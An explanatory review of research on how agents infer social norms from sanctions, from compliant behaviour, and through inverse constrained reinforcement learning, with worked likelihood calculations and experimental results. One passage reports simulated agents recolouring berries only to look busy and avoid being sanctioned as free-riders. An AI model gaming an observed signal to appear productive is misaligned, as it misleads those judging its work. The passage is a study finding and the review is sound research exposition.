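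The simulated restaurant had 25 customers who tipped, 21 who didn't, and four waiters who punished some of the non-tippers. When the observer looked back only one event from a sanction, tipping was its only candidate rule in 5% of 20 attempts, one of several in 65%, and missing in 30%. Tipping was the only candidate in 55% of attempts when the observer looked back three events and in 85% when it looked back five. Looking back ten events was no better, because customers did at most five different things before a sanction. An observer in a real restaurant wouldn't know in advance how far back to look.

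An observer that set both mining thresholds to 100% had nine candidate norms to ask about, and one that set both to 50% had 57. An agent with a fixed memory of five steps needed 99 attempts to find the norm, while one that extended its memory after each failure needed 28. In one run, the waiters stopped punishing at step 300, and every agent had dropped the norm by step 500. The waiters resumed at step 600, and by step 850 all the agents had learned it again.

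A newcomer to a real group doesn't know whether a sanction is for an act or an omission. Savarimuthu and colleagues recommend looking for obligations first, so that the observer doesn't mistake innocent acts, such as paying, for prohibited ones, but they left this for future work. They also acknowledge that their observer, like the Bayesian one, needs sanctions to be prompt, and that it can't detect when someone silently thinks less of a neighbour.

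### Training a network to predict punishment

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) studied groups that start with no norms. Their agents punish one another, learn what the group tends to punish, and adjust their own punishments to match, so they help create the norms they are learning. The researchers call this design the Classifier Norm Model, because each agent has a neural network, the classifier, that sorts scenes by whether the group would approve of them.

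An agent punishes another by zapping it with a short-range beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. If the target is hit again while marked, it loses 10 points and disappears from the game for 25 steps.

Vinitsky and colleagues define a sanctioning opportunity as any moment when one agent is able to zap another. The event counts as disapproval if the agent zaps and as approval if it does anything else. They compare this to counting every moment that someone within earshot doesn't honk as approval of one's driving. All agents receive a record of every opportunity, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it zapped.

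The classifier learns from this record by minimising a cross-entropy loss, which is a standard measure of how badly a set of predicted probabilities fits what happened:

loss = −(1/M) × the sum, over all M opportunities, of [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))]

Here c is the scene just before the decision, z is 1 if the agent zapped and 0 if it didn't, and Ψ(c) is the classifier's estimate of the probability of a zap. When that estimate is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 if the agent zaps and 2.3 if it doesn't.

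Counting silence as approval gives the classifier many more examples and lets it learn from compliance, which the sanction model of Cranefield and colleagues ignores. But much of that silence is unrelated to approval. An agent can't move and zap in the same step, so it may not zap simply because it is moving. If agents zap at only a small fraction of opportunities, a classifier trained on the raw record would predict that the group approves of nearly everything.

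Vinitsky and colleagues reduce this problem by giving punished and unpunished examples equal total weight when they train the network. They take up to 32 punished and 1,024 unpunished examples at a time, average the loss for each set separately, and weight the two averages equally. Suppose that agents zap at 3% of all opportunities but at 6% of those where the other agent is grey. An accurate classifier would give grey agents a score of 0.06 if trained on raw counts, but about 0.67 if trained with equal weights. In effect, equal weighting gives a scene a score above 0.5 whenever agents punish in that scene more often than they do on average.

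The score affects behaviour through an extra reward, which depends on whether an agent punishes in line with the group:

| What the agent does | Score of 0.5 or more | Score below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zaps | gains α | loses β |
| Doesn't zap | 0 | 0 |

An agent therefore gets a bonus for joining in the group's punishments and a penalty for punishing what the group accepts, but it is not penalized for staying out. In the main experiments the penalty was twice the bonus. The agents learn everything else, including how to avoid getting zapped, by trial and error from the points they win and lose in the game.

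### Berries, pollution and bandwagons

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in two games where agents benefit from working together but each would rather leave the work to others. In the first, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries. They can replant any patch in another colour, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half of the agents get two points for a red berry and one for any other, and the other half get two points for green. The group does best by filling the field with one colour, but the agents disagree about which, and planting takes time away from eating. In the second game, apples grow faster when agents clean up one of two types of pollution and leave the other, but not when they clean both equally.

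Agents change colour according to what they last planted or cleaned, and usually turn grey once they have been eating without working. A potential punisher can therefore see who has been free-riding.

In the berry game, agents received a bonus of 0.2 points for zapping in line with the group and a penalty of 0.4 for zapping against it. Over 20 runs, the most common colour filled more than half of the field on average, and the agents earned more than similar agents without the classifier, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishments. In the cleaning game, with a bonus of 1 and a penalty of 2, the agents mostly concentrated on one type of pollution over ten runs, and again earned more. The total number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the gains came from how the agents used zaps rather than from punishing less.

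Vinitsky and colleagues attribute the results to a bandwagon effect. Early in training, the agents act almost at random, but by chance they may zap grey or green agents slightly more than others. The classifiers learn this pattern, and the bonus encourages all the agents to follow it, which strengthens it. The equal weighting probably helps, since a colour scores above 0.5 if it is punished at even a slightly higher rate than average.

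Agents can settle on a poor norm by chance. In some runs they settled on planting blue berries, which none of them preferred. Agents in those runs had happened to plant blue early on and to punish free-riders, so the classifiers learned to classify planting blue as approved. This is still better than having no norm, because under the game's growth rule a field of one colour produces about three times as many berries as an even mixture. But the agents would have earned about 50% more per berry, on average, if they had settled on red or green. A newcomer that learned to plant blue in such a group would have learned the group's norm correctly, even though the norm was poor.

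Agents also zap each other for selfish reasons, especially to reach food before a rival. The model treats every zap as disapproval, so these attacks are labeled as sanctions in the training data. They mislead a classifier more than random noise would because they happen in particular situations. A classifier could learn that the group disapproves of anyone standing near a ripe berry, and would then reward agents for zapping whoever stands there. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first patterns their classifiers learned may have been of this kind.

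Judging agents by their colour caused another problem. Once one kind of berry filled most of the field, there was little left to replant, so hard-working agents turned grey when they ate, and others mistook them for free-riders. In response, the agents kept recolouring berries just to look busy. The researchers stopped this by making agents less likely to turn grey as the field became more uniform. Nobody can adjust the rules like this in a real group, and people who have finished their work may have good reason to look busy.

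### What the model depends on

Vinitsky and colleagues changed one part of the model at a time in the cleaning game, with ten runs for each change. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves earned more than agents without a classifier, but less than agents with access to the full public record. They probably had a less reliable idea of the norm because they had fewer examples. This matters for a newcomer in a canteen, who also sees only some of the sanctions.

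The exact size of the bonus and penalty mattered less. When the researchers set both to 0.9, earnings fell slightly but stayed above those of agents without a classifier. An apple was worth one point, slightly more than the penalty, so an agent could make a small profit by zapping an innocent rival to take its apple.

The model's results depended on when the classifier stopped learning. In the main version of the cleaning game, the researchers froze the classifier after 50 million steps, while the agents went on learning how to act. When the researchers let it keep learning, the group's earnings rose sharply and then quickly fell. They could not establish why, but offered two possible explanations.

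One is that free-riding disappears faster than punishment does. Agents still occasionally punish others as they explore, and by then most of those they punish are cooperating, so the classifier learns to classify cooperation as disapproved of. The equal weighting may make this worse, because a handful of mistaken punishments counts as much as all the occasions when nobody was punished.

The other explanation is that the classifier forgets. Once enforcement has stopped free-riding, there are no new examples of free-riders being zapped, and a neural network can lose the ability to recognise cases that no longer appear in its training data. Free-riding would then return because the agents no longer recognise it as an offence.

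Freezing the classifier avoids both problems, but the agent then can't learn about later changes in the norm. Savarimuthu's agents, by contrast, forget a norm soon after the punishments stop, even if everyone still cares about it.

The classifier is also limited to norms whose violations are visible in a single image. It can detect free-riding, which is a failure to work, only because the game turns free-riders grey. Without that cue, a free-rider would look much like any other agent, and the classifier would face the same problem as the observer in the restaurant. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest using short videos instead, which would show what each agent did before the sanction.

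### Later work

The event-mining agents and the Classifier Norm Model both assume that an agent can recognise sanctions from the start. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) drops this assumption. It treats a sanction as communication, and newcomers must learn the convention that determines whether it means approval or disapproval. It also puts more weight on what onlookers learn from a sanction than on how much it hurts the target. This account seems closer to life in a canteen, where a newcomer might at first mistake sarcastic applause for praise, but it leaves the observer with even more to infer.

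Wynn and colleagues used a less obvious sanction. Their newcomer is a language model that joins a group of other models discussing exam questions. If its message breaks a hidden norm, such as one requiring a particular symbol, the others reply only "No response." and withhold their answers. One method they tried compares the newcomer's rejected messages with messages from established members, much like the search for the missing tip. The newcomer often copied members' personal quirks along with the norm. The rejected messages would have lacked both, just as tips and folded napkins were both missing in the restaurant. To separate the norm from a quirk, the newcomer would have to detect that members without the quirk still got answers.

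In NormGym, by contrast, a red cross appears on any agent that breaks the hidden norm, so sanctions are easy to recognise. Li and colleagues used it to test standard reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error from their own rewards and penalties. They trained a separate learner on each norm for a million steps. The better of two versions completed its task without a violation in 12.7% of test episodes. That fell to 2% when the room had a different layout, so it had evidently learned little about the norm from learning to avoid penalties in one room.

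The best language model tested, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of episodes in the familiar layout after just 200 steps of interaction. But the language models learned mainly from their own punishments, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from behaviour that went unpunished. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this supposed rule while other agents made 173 moves that broke it without a single sanction. Since every real violation in NormGym draws a sanction, the first of those moves was enough to rule it out.

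## What ordinary behaviour says about the rules

A group can follow its norms so reliably that nobody ever has to punish anyone. A newcomer can still learn those norms from how people behave, because people who follow a norm avoid the options it rules out and choose the remaining ones more often than they otherwise would. Suppose that without a norm, half of all diners would leave their trays on the table. If twenty diners in a row return their trays to the rack, a norm is a much better explanation than chance.

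### Places that everyone visits or avoids

Oren and Meneguzzi designed an observer for groups in which everyone complies. It depends on plan recognition, which means working out from someone's actions what they want to achieve and which plan they are following. The observer already knows all the plans that the agents could use, such as the routes through a road network. It takes four steps for each journey it sees:

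1. Identify the traveller's plan and goal.
2. List the other plans that lead from the same starting point to the same goal.
3. Keep a place on the list of possible obligations only if every traveller with that goal has gone through it so far.
4. Add to the list of possible prohibitions any place that the traveller could have gone through but didn't, and remove any place that a traveller has used.

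One example is a ban on travelling via London. If people flying from Aberdeen to Paris always change planes somewhere else, even though a London connection exists, the observer will list travelling via London as possibly prohibited.

A single violation can mislead this observer. It permanently rules out a ban on London if one traveller changes planes there, and an obligation to make a stop if one traveller skips it. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore wrote a second version that counts the journeys that fit each candidate norm and those that don't, and keeps the candidate if the ratio passes a threshold.

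Counting makes the observer more tolerant of violations, but the observer still can't tell why people avoid a place. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that travellers may all go the same way because there is no other route or because the others cost more. An observer who has seen only a few journeys also lists many false obligations, since a few travellers can easily take the same road by chance.

Cranefield and colleagues compared the counting version of the plan-recognition observer with their own Bayesian observer on a simulated network of 35 places with seven norms. They scored each observer by the journeys it would then make. Precision was the share of those journeys that complied with the real norms, and recall was the share of all compliant journeys that the inferred norms would allow. When agents ignored the norms 1% of the time, the plan-recognition observer's recall was 11% after one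 journey and zero after five. By then it had inferred about 28 norms, which together ruled out every journey the real norms allowed.

The Bayesian observer had a recall of 86% after five journeys and 96% after 20. It had some advantage in the test because it also saw sanctions and the researchers had written the norms in the notation it used. Even so, its precision after 20 journeys was only 65%, so about a third of its own journeys would have broken a norm.

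### How much a compliant choice is worth

To learn from compliance as well as from sanctions, Cranefield and colleagues also model how agents choose their routes. They assume that an agent first lists all the plans for reaching its goal. With probability p, it then decides to respect the norm and picks at random among the plans that comply. Otherwise it picks at random among all the plans, so it may still comply by accident.

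Suppose there are n equally likely plans, of which m comply. Without the norm, the agent picks any particular plan with probability 1/n. With the norm, the probabilities are:

- a particular plan that complies: p/m + (1 − p)/n
- a particular plan that breaks the norm: (1 − p)/n

Dividing each by 1/n gives the likelihood ratios:

- compliant choice: p × n/m + (1 − p)
- violation: 1 − p

The temptation rate in this model is 1 − m/n, the share of plans that break the norm. It is how often people would do the forbidden thing if there were no norm against it. The table shows how many compliant choices in a row an observer would need to see to move from even odds to 100 to 1 when p is 0.99.

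| Temptation rate | Ratio for one compliant choice | Compliant choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.99 | 7 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 45 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 463 |

Compliance is informative only where people would have been tempted to do something else, because the evidence for a norm is the absence of violations that would otherwise be expected. If there is no norm and one plan in a hundred would break the supposed one, 463 choices should include four or five violations, and the chance of seeing none is about 1%. With only seven choices, the chance of seeing none is 93%, so seven compliant choices are very weak evidence of a norm.

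A violation divides the odds that the norm exists by 100 whatever the temptation rate, so it cancels 7, 45 or 463 compliant choices, depending on that rate. If agents respected the norm only 70% of the time, an observer who knew this would need not many more compliant choices in a row (9, 62 or 654) to raise the odds a hundredfold, but a violation would divide the odds by only about three. The compliance rate therefore mostly affects how much the observer learns from violations, while the temptation rate determines how much the observer learns from compliance.

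Obligations can be much easier to learn from behaviour, because they may leave people with few options. If only one plan in ten would include a stop without a rule requiring it, each agent that makes the stop multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 9.9. Two such agents raise even odds to almost 100 to 1.

Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, applied the same reasoning to a simulated robot arm that moves five blocks among three zones. After the arm puts a red block in zone 1, the hidden norm requires it to put the next block in zone 2, though a square block may also go in zone 3. After any other move, the norm allows all three zones, so the observer learns nothing from where the next block goes. When the norm applies to a round block, only one of the three zones complies, so a compliant move is almost three times as likely with the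 norm as without it, if the arm nearly always complies.

This observer generates a random norm from a grammar instead of choosing from a list of candidates. It then repeatedly replaces a random part of the norm and tends to keep changes that make the norm more probable given the observed moves. The real norm, or one with the same effect, ranked as most probable as long as the arm ignored the norm in at most about 25% of its runs. Above that rate, "no norm" sometimes ranked higher. Cranefield and Dhiman told the observer how often the arm ignored the norm, but a newcomer would have to estimate this.

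### Estimating temptation

An observer that gets the temptation rate wrong can become almost certain of a norm that doesn't exist. Suppose the canteen's rack stands beside the only exit, so everyone returns their tray even without a norm, but the observer assumes that half the diners would rather not. After it sees seven diners return their trays, its odds for a tray norm rise from even to more than 100 to 1.

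In their examples, Cranefield and colleagues give every plan equal weight, as if agents were as willing to take a long detour as the direct route. An observer that reasoned this way would take the lack of walkers on a muddy footpath as evidence of a ban. Their formula also allows unequal weights, with total weights replacing the counts n and m. They expected weighting plans by cost to make the observer's learning faster and more accurate, but left it for future work.

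Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, compared behaviour with random action instead. Their observer watches demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of actions by an agent that knows the task. In one example, a robot has to reach a charging tile without touching lava, and if it has been through water it must dry off before charging. If all rules are equally likely at the start, the probability of a rule after N demonstrations is roughly proportional to:

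exp(N × [a ln(a/r) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − r))])

Here a is the share of demonstrations that satisfy the rule, and r is the share of random action sequences that satisfy it. The observer discards any rule that the demonstrators satisfy less often than chance.

Suppose demonstrators satisfy a rule 90% of the time. If random action would satisfy it 50% of the time, 13 demonstrations are enough to favour the rule by 100 to 1 over the assumption that anything is allowed. If random action would satisfy it 89% of the time, the observer needs nearly 9,000. When demonstrators always satisfy the rule, each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 1/r, where r is the probability that random action would satisfy it. The formula from Cranefield and colleagues gives the same result.

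Random action is a poor model of what a robot would do without a rule, though. A robot moving at random would often enter lava, so the observer would count every robot that avoids lava as strong evidence of a rule, even though robots have good reason to avoid it anyway. An observer that knows the robot's goal can do better, which is the idea behind constraint inference.

People seem to allow for what others want when they interpret behaviour. Tan and Ong asked 200 adults in the United States about a diner with a tray and about someone who might drop paper in the street. Some participants estimated how common the norms and desires were and how these would affect behaviour. Tan and Ong used these estimates in several models to predict what other participants would infer from the person's actions. Predictions from a model based only on norms correlated weakly with those participants' inferences,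 at 0.38 for the tray and 0.46 for the litter. The correlations were between 0.83 and 0.98 for models that combined norms and desires. A model based only on desires reached 0.94 for the tray but only 0.77 for the litter.

The participants also expected people to want different things where a norm exists than where it doesn't. This makes the temptation rate harder to estimate, because it describes what people would do without the norm, and the observer may meet only people who grew up with it. If these people have come to like returning their trays, the observer could easily mistake the norm for a shared taste.

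Li and colleagues avoided some of these problems in NormGym by making the shortest route in every test episode break the hidden norm, so an agent that ignores the norm can't pass just by taking the shortest route. They also recruited 50 people to play the newcomer. Most said they learned either from watching others or equally from others and from their own violations.

Researchers who use records of real events cannot set up situations that tempt anyone to break a rule. In *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020) looked for norms in sequences of actions between pairs of countries, taken from a database of news events. Their model with norms fitted the data significantly better than a probabilistic model of events without norms. This is good evidence that countries' behaviour follows regular patterns, but countries might have kept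 to the same patterns out of self-interest, and there is no record of how they would behave without norms.

### Observers that treat others as planners

Oldenburg and Tan estimate temptation from what the other agents stand to gain. Their framework is a norm-augmented Markov game. In an ordinary Markov game, several agents act in a shared world, each for its own reward, and their combined actions determine what happens next. The augmented version also gives each agent beliefs about which norms the group shares, and subtracts an expected penalty for breaking those norms from the agent's reward.

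The observer assumes that everyone else plans ahead and knows the norms for certain. For each candidate norm, it works out how good each available action would be for an agent that followed the norm. It then assumes that agents choose by a Boltzmann rule, under which they usually, but not always, pick the better action:

P(action | situation, norm) ∝ exp(Q(situation, action, norm))

Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action, less a penalty if the action breaks the norm.

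Compliance is stronger evidence of a norm when the agent had something to gain by breaking it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the candidate norm bans entering a neighbour's land and carries a penalty of one point. An agent passes an apple on that land, and going in to take it is worth one point more than walking on, before any penalty. Without the norm, the agent walks on with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. With the norm, the two options are equally good, so the probability is 50%, and walking on has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 in favour of the norm. If there is no apple, and going in would take effort worth one point, the agent walks on with probability 73% without the norm and 88% with it, a ratio of only 1.2.

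In the experiments, the observer begins with a 5% belief in each norm and starts to obey a norm once its belief reaches 95%. For that to happen, the odds it assigns to the norm must rise by a factor of 361. With these invented figures, the observer would need to see 10 agents walk past an apple, or 32 walk past bare ground.

Oldenburg and Tan tested the method in their simulated orchard, where apples grow back faster when there are more of them nearby and more slowly when the river is dirty. Three experienced agents, a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian", followed up to five norms. Two were prohibitions on taking apples in certain places, and three were obligations to do with cleaning the river and paying for it. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps while also acting for itself, and had 68 candidate norms to consider. Nobody punished anyone. The researchers ran each version 13 times.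 With all five norms in force, the averages were:

| Steps observed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 225 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

Precision here is the share of the newcomer's accepted norms that were real, and recall is the share of real norms that the newcomer accepted. Precision and recall cannot be compared with the figures for journeys, which measure behaviour.

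The newcomer found most of the norms in 300 steps, while agents that learn norms from sanctions by trial and error need millions. But it needs a fairly accurate model of its world and much more computation at each step. The comparison is a little unfair to those agents, because they have to learn how to act as well as what the norms are.

The newcomer had the least success learning that the farmer was obliged to pay the cleaner. Its belief in that norm rose from 5% to only about 40% on average. To pay, the farmer had to run after the cleaner, which was hard, and the newcomer often took the farmer's failure to pay as a sign that there was no such norm. A person might have seen the farmer running after the cleaner with apples and concluded that it was at least trying to pay.

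### Why the newcomer inferred too many norms

A precision of 0.32 means about two-thirds of the norms the newcomer accepted were false. Together with the recall, it implies the newcomer ended up with about 13 norms, nine of them false. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, precision was 0.06, which again implies about nine false norms. Precision fell steadily as the newcomer watched.

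Oldenburg and Tan found that in some runs the newcomer mistook facts about the orchard for rules. For example, it inferred that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so it never got that dirty, and no agent had ever moved in those conditions. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

The newcomer's belief in this ban may have risen because the newcomer expects others to plan ahead. Agents who would have to stand still beside a very dirty river have an extra reason to clean it early, and these agents did clean it early. Without that expectation, the rise is hard to explain, because a rule about a situation that never arises should have a likelihood ratio of 1.

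Many of the false norms also overlapped with real ones. If cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty, they must also clean it when it is more than 40% dirty, and the candidates included seven such thresholds for each role. The newcomer keeps a separate probability for each norm and updates it as if no other norm existed, so every norm that could explain the cleaning gets full credit. Comparing whole sets of norms would be better, because once one norm had explained the cleaning, the others would get little credit for it. But 68 candidates make about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets, which is far too many to compare.

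These overlapping norms are mostly harmless, because a cleaner that starts at 30% will rarely face a river that is 40% dirty. A false ban on moving could do much more harm. The number of false norms therefore doesn't measure how badly the newcomer would behave, which is a good reason to score observers by their behaviour, as Cranefield and colleagues do.

### Passing norms on and inventing new ones

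When all five norms were in force in the orchard, the agents collected more total reward and fewer fields dried out. Oldenburg and Tan then tested whether a group could keep its norms as members died and newcomers replaced them. They used six agents, two in each role, and three of the six knew the norms at the start. Each newcomer began with a 5% belief in every norm.

A prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, probably because a newcomer could learn it from all five other agents. But the group forgot all of its obligations, even when agents lived for 600 steps. This surprised the researchers because the newcomer in the first experiment had learned most of the obligations in 300 steps.

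Part of the reason is that only the two agents in a role performed its duties, so a newcomer in that role had just one agent to learn from. The way agents dealt with uncertainty probably also mattered. Every ten steps, they drew a set of norms at random, according to their beliefs, and followed those instead of waiting until they were 95% sure of a norm. An agent on its way to clean the river could draw a set without the obligation to clean and turn back. The others then saw less cleaning and had less reason to believe in the obligation, so they were more likely to turn back too.

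In the last experiment, three newcomers started with no existing norms to learn. They also followed randomly drawn norms, this time for 15 steps at a time, and gradually came to agree on several. Many of these were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east, which seems to have emerged in about six of the 13 runs.

An agent that was only trying out this ban behaved like one that knew it was a norm. The others took its behaviour as evidence that the ban was a norm, because under this method each agent assumes that everyone else already knows the norms. The agents could therefore become almost certain of a norm that had begun as a random choice.

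## Inferring forbidden actions with inverse reinforcement learning

In the orchard, the newcomer had a list of 68 candidate norms. An observer doesn't need such a list if it has a map of its surroundings and knows what people are trying to achieve. It works out what they would do if nothing were forbidden, compares this with what they actually do, and looks for a ban that would explain the difference.

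### From rewards to constraints

The idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner sees demonstrations of a good policy and infers the goals, expressed as a reward, that would explain them. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner gets rewards and looks for a good policy.

Many different rewards fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero for every action, for example, is consistent with anything people do, because it makes no action better than any other. A reward that fits closely can also be needlessly complicated. If diners always walk round the edge of the canteen, an observer could explain this by giving every floor tile in the middle its own small penalty. A simpler explanation is that diners want to reach the door and mustn't cross the middle.

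Constraint inference assumes the goal is known and infers which actions must have been forbidden. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) argue that the goal is often easy to write down, while the things to avoid along the way are not. In their example, an agent can reach its goal by either of two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but an expert that knows the constraints takes the upper one because a lion is sitting on the lower one. The simulator used to train a new agent doesn't include the lion, but the new agent can still learn from the expert's detour to avoid the lower bridge.

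As with plan recognition, though, the observer can't tell why people avoid the bridge, since a rule against using it would cause the same detour as the lion.

### The likeliest constraint

Much of the later work builds on Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their observer assumes that an expert usually, but not always, takes a path with a high total reward:

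P(path | constraints) = exp(R(path)) / Z(constraints) if the path breaks no constraint, and 0 if it does

R(path) is the total reward along the path. Z(constraints) is the sum of exp(R) over all paths that the constraints allow, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann rule from the orchard, applied to whole paths instead of single actions.

A new constraint removes paths from the sum without changing the reward of the paths that experts took, so the demonstrated paths become more probable. If the removed paths made up a share q of the expected behaviour, each demonstration becomes 1/(1 − q) times as likely. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most expected behaviour without removing any demonstration. The share q is the temptation rate, and the plan-based likelihood from Cranefield and colleagues gives the same factor if everyone complies.

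Suppose that three routes lead to a goal, and that without constraints 60% of travellers would take the first, 30% the second and 10% the third. The observer sees ten demonstrations, all on the second route.

| Forbidden routes | Probability of each demonstration | Likelihood of all ten, relative to no ban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1 |
| Third | 0.33 | 2.9 |
| First | 0.75 | 9,500 |
| First and third | 1 | 169,000 |

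The observer has good reason to think that the first route is forbidden, because most travellers would have taken it if it were allowed. Forbidding the third route as well makes the demonstrations another 18 times as likely, although nothing shows that it is forbidden. If only the first route were forbidden, a quarter of travellers would take the third, and ten in a row would avoid it by chance about 6% of the time. An observer that initially gave a ban on the third route a 5% probability would now give it about 48%. But Scobee and Sastry treat all constraints as equally probable at the start, so a ban on an unused route always looks like an improvement, even after a single demonstration.

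A single demonstration on the first route would instead rule out a ban on that route, whatever the other ten travellers did, because the formula gives a forbidden path a probability of zero.

Real environments have far too many combinations of possible bans to compare. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider bans on single states, single actions and single features, such as a type of ground, and add them one at a time:

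1. Calculate what share of expected paths would include each state, action or feature.
2. Discard every candidate ban that a demonstration breaks.
3. Add the ban that removes the largest share of the expected paths.
4. Recalculate the expected paths and repeat, until the next ban would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold.

This is a greedy search, which takes the best next step without looking further ahead, so it can miss the best combination. Two greedy choices still remove at least 75% as much expected behaviour as the best possible pair, and for larger sets the figure never falls below about 63%.

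The threshold applies to the average improvement per demonstration, measured on a logarithmic scale. In the example, the ban on the first route scores 0.92 and the ban on the third 0.29. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their main tests, so their observer would accept both bans. It would do so even after one demonstration instead of ten, because the average would be the same. More demonstrations would prevent the ban on the third route only if somebody used that route in one of them.

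### Tests on a grid and on people

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right one by short paths. With 100 demonstrations, the observer correctly identified forbidden squares, a forbidden action and a forbidden feature. It didn't detect a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for the bottom right would almost never do that anyway. Missing this rule would matter only if the observer had to travel towards the top-left corner. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the observer inferred constraints that fitted the demonstrations closely, but many of those constraints were false.

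In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares and estimated the reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The observer correctly inferred that something blocked the middle. It missed some of the obstacle's squares, but anyone avoiding the squares it did mark was unlikely to cross the missed ones. It also marked three clear squares.

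The recordings of the empty floor gave the researchers a direct measure of the temptation rate, which a newcomer to a group rarely has.

### Why these methods forbid too much

Scobee and Sastry warn that an observer free to forbid any combination of states and actions would always fit the observed behaviour best by forbidding everything it hadn't seen. They avoid this by limiting the candidate prohibitions and stopping early, before too many are added. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of candidates with a neural network that scores each action in each situation between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). They penalise low scores so that the network forbids as little as possible.

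Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) found these precautions insufficient in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. They argue that constraint inference typically forbids everything the expert did not do, because demonstrations of one task cover only a small part of what is allowed. An observer that has only watched people make toast has never seen anyone open the dishwasher, and might conclude that opening it is forbidden.

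Their remedy is to learn from several tasks at once. A rule against breaking plates applies both to making toast and to washing up, while the reasons for staying away from the dishwasher apply only to making toast. The method alternates between two steps:

1. For each task, train a learner to collect as much reward as it can under the current constraint.
2. Change the constraint to penalise what the learners do but the experts don't, using the data from all tasks together.

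If an expert in any task goes somewhere, the shared constraint must allow it. As with Tan and Ong's many strangers, variety in what people want helps the observer separate norms from desires.

Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze, where a four-legged robot could walk through the walls but broke the constraint by doing so. Each of the ten tasks had a different combination of start and goal. The map had 100 squares, 36 of them wall. A network trained on one task marked all 36 correctly but also marked 15 open squares as wall, which would have made more than half of the tasks impossible. Training a separate network on each task and averaging the results was no better, with 16 false walls. A single network trained on all ten tasks reproduced the map exactly.

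Averaging fails because most of the separate networks are trained on data in which no one uses a given corridor, and they outweigh the few whose data includes its use. A shared network can learn that the corridor is open from one expert's use of it.

In general, though, an observer needs many tasks to be sure of the exact constraint. Kim and colleagues prove that it can identify the constraint uniquely if it sees as many distinct experts as there are state-action pairs, meaning combinations of a situation and an action available in it. The constraint has one unknown value for each pair, so the observer needs that many independent pieces of information. A grid of 100 squares with four moves from each would require 400 experts. Each expert must also do as well as the constraint allows, be able to get more reward by breaking it, and behave in a way that no mixture of the others could reproduce.

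Kim and colleagues consider this goal unnecessarily ambitious, because an agent doesn't need to know the rules for places it will never have reason to visit. They also prove a weaker result, that if tasks come at random from a fixed range, an observer that has seen enough of them can learn a constraint that keeps it, on average, nearly as safe as the experts in new tasks from that range. The number of tasks it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

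Both results assume that the same constraint applies to every expert. In a canteen, cooks may go behind the counter but diners may not. An observer that pooled their behaviour would conclude that anyone may go there, so pooling can make the observer too permissive as well as less cautious. To avoid this, the observer would have to work out people's roles first or learn a separate constraint for each role.

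### Forbidding the unseen on purpose

Some researchers accept excessive caution for the sake of safety. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which Kim and colleagues contrast with their own method, treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe. The learner may only combine behaviours that experts have demonstrated, for example by following one expert's route on some days and another's on the rest. If each expert keeps within a limit on average, any such mixture does too.

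With this approach, the observer doesn't need to know what the experts wanted, so it can't go wrong by misjudging their temptations. But as Kim and colleagues point out, a learner that can only replay old behaviour may do very badly at a new task. A robot that has only seen people make toast would have no permitted way to wash a plate.

*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) uses a similar rule to extract norms before the agent starts learning its task. If the observer has seen only one action in a given state, it treats that action as obligatory. If it has seen several, it treats them all as permitted, and in both cases it treats everything else as forbidden. The agent then learns by trial and error, but only has to choose where the demonstrations show more than one permitted action.

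They tested this in a simulated supermarket with norms against shoplifting, bumping into shelves and crowding other shoppers. The first task was to fetch a shopping basket. After 1,000 demonstrations, the agent had an obligatory action in 278 of the 349 squares where it had to choose a move. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of training and broke no norms. An ordinary reinforcement learner took about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. In the full shopping task, another ordinary learner sometimes broke norms more than 50 times in a single early attempt.

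This is an efficient way to behave well but a poor way to learn the norms. None of the supermarket's norms prescribes a particular route to the baskets. The demonstrations all came from one trained agent, which mostly made the same choice whenever it reached the same square, and the observer mistook these habits for obligations. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may merely be the best one available, and a "forbidden" one may merely be inefficient.

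They also compared two complete shopping trips, looking for changes at locations common to both. From these changes, the observer inferred that shoppers must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Paying is certainly a norm, but someone buying a single onion has no duty to carry a basket.

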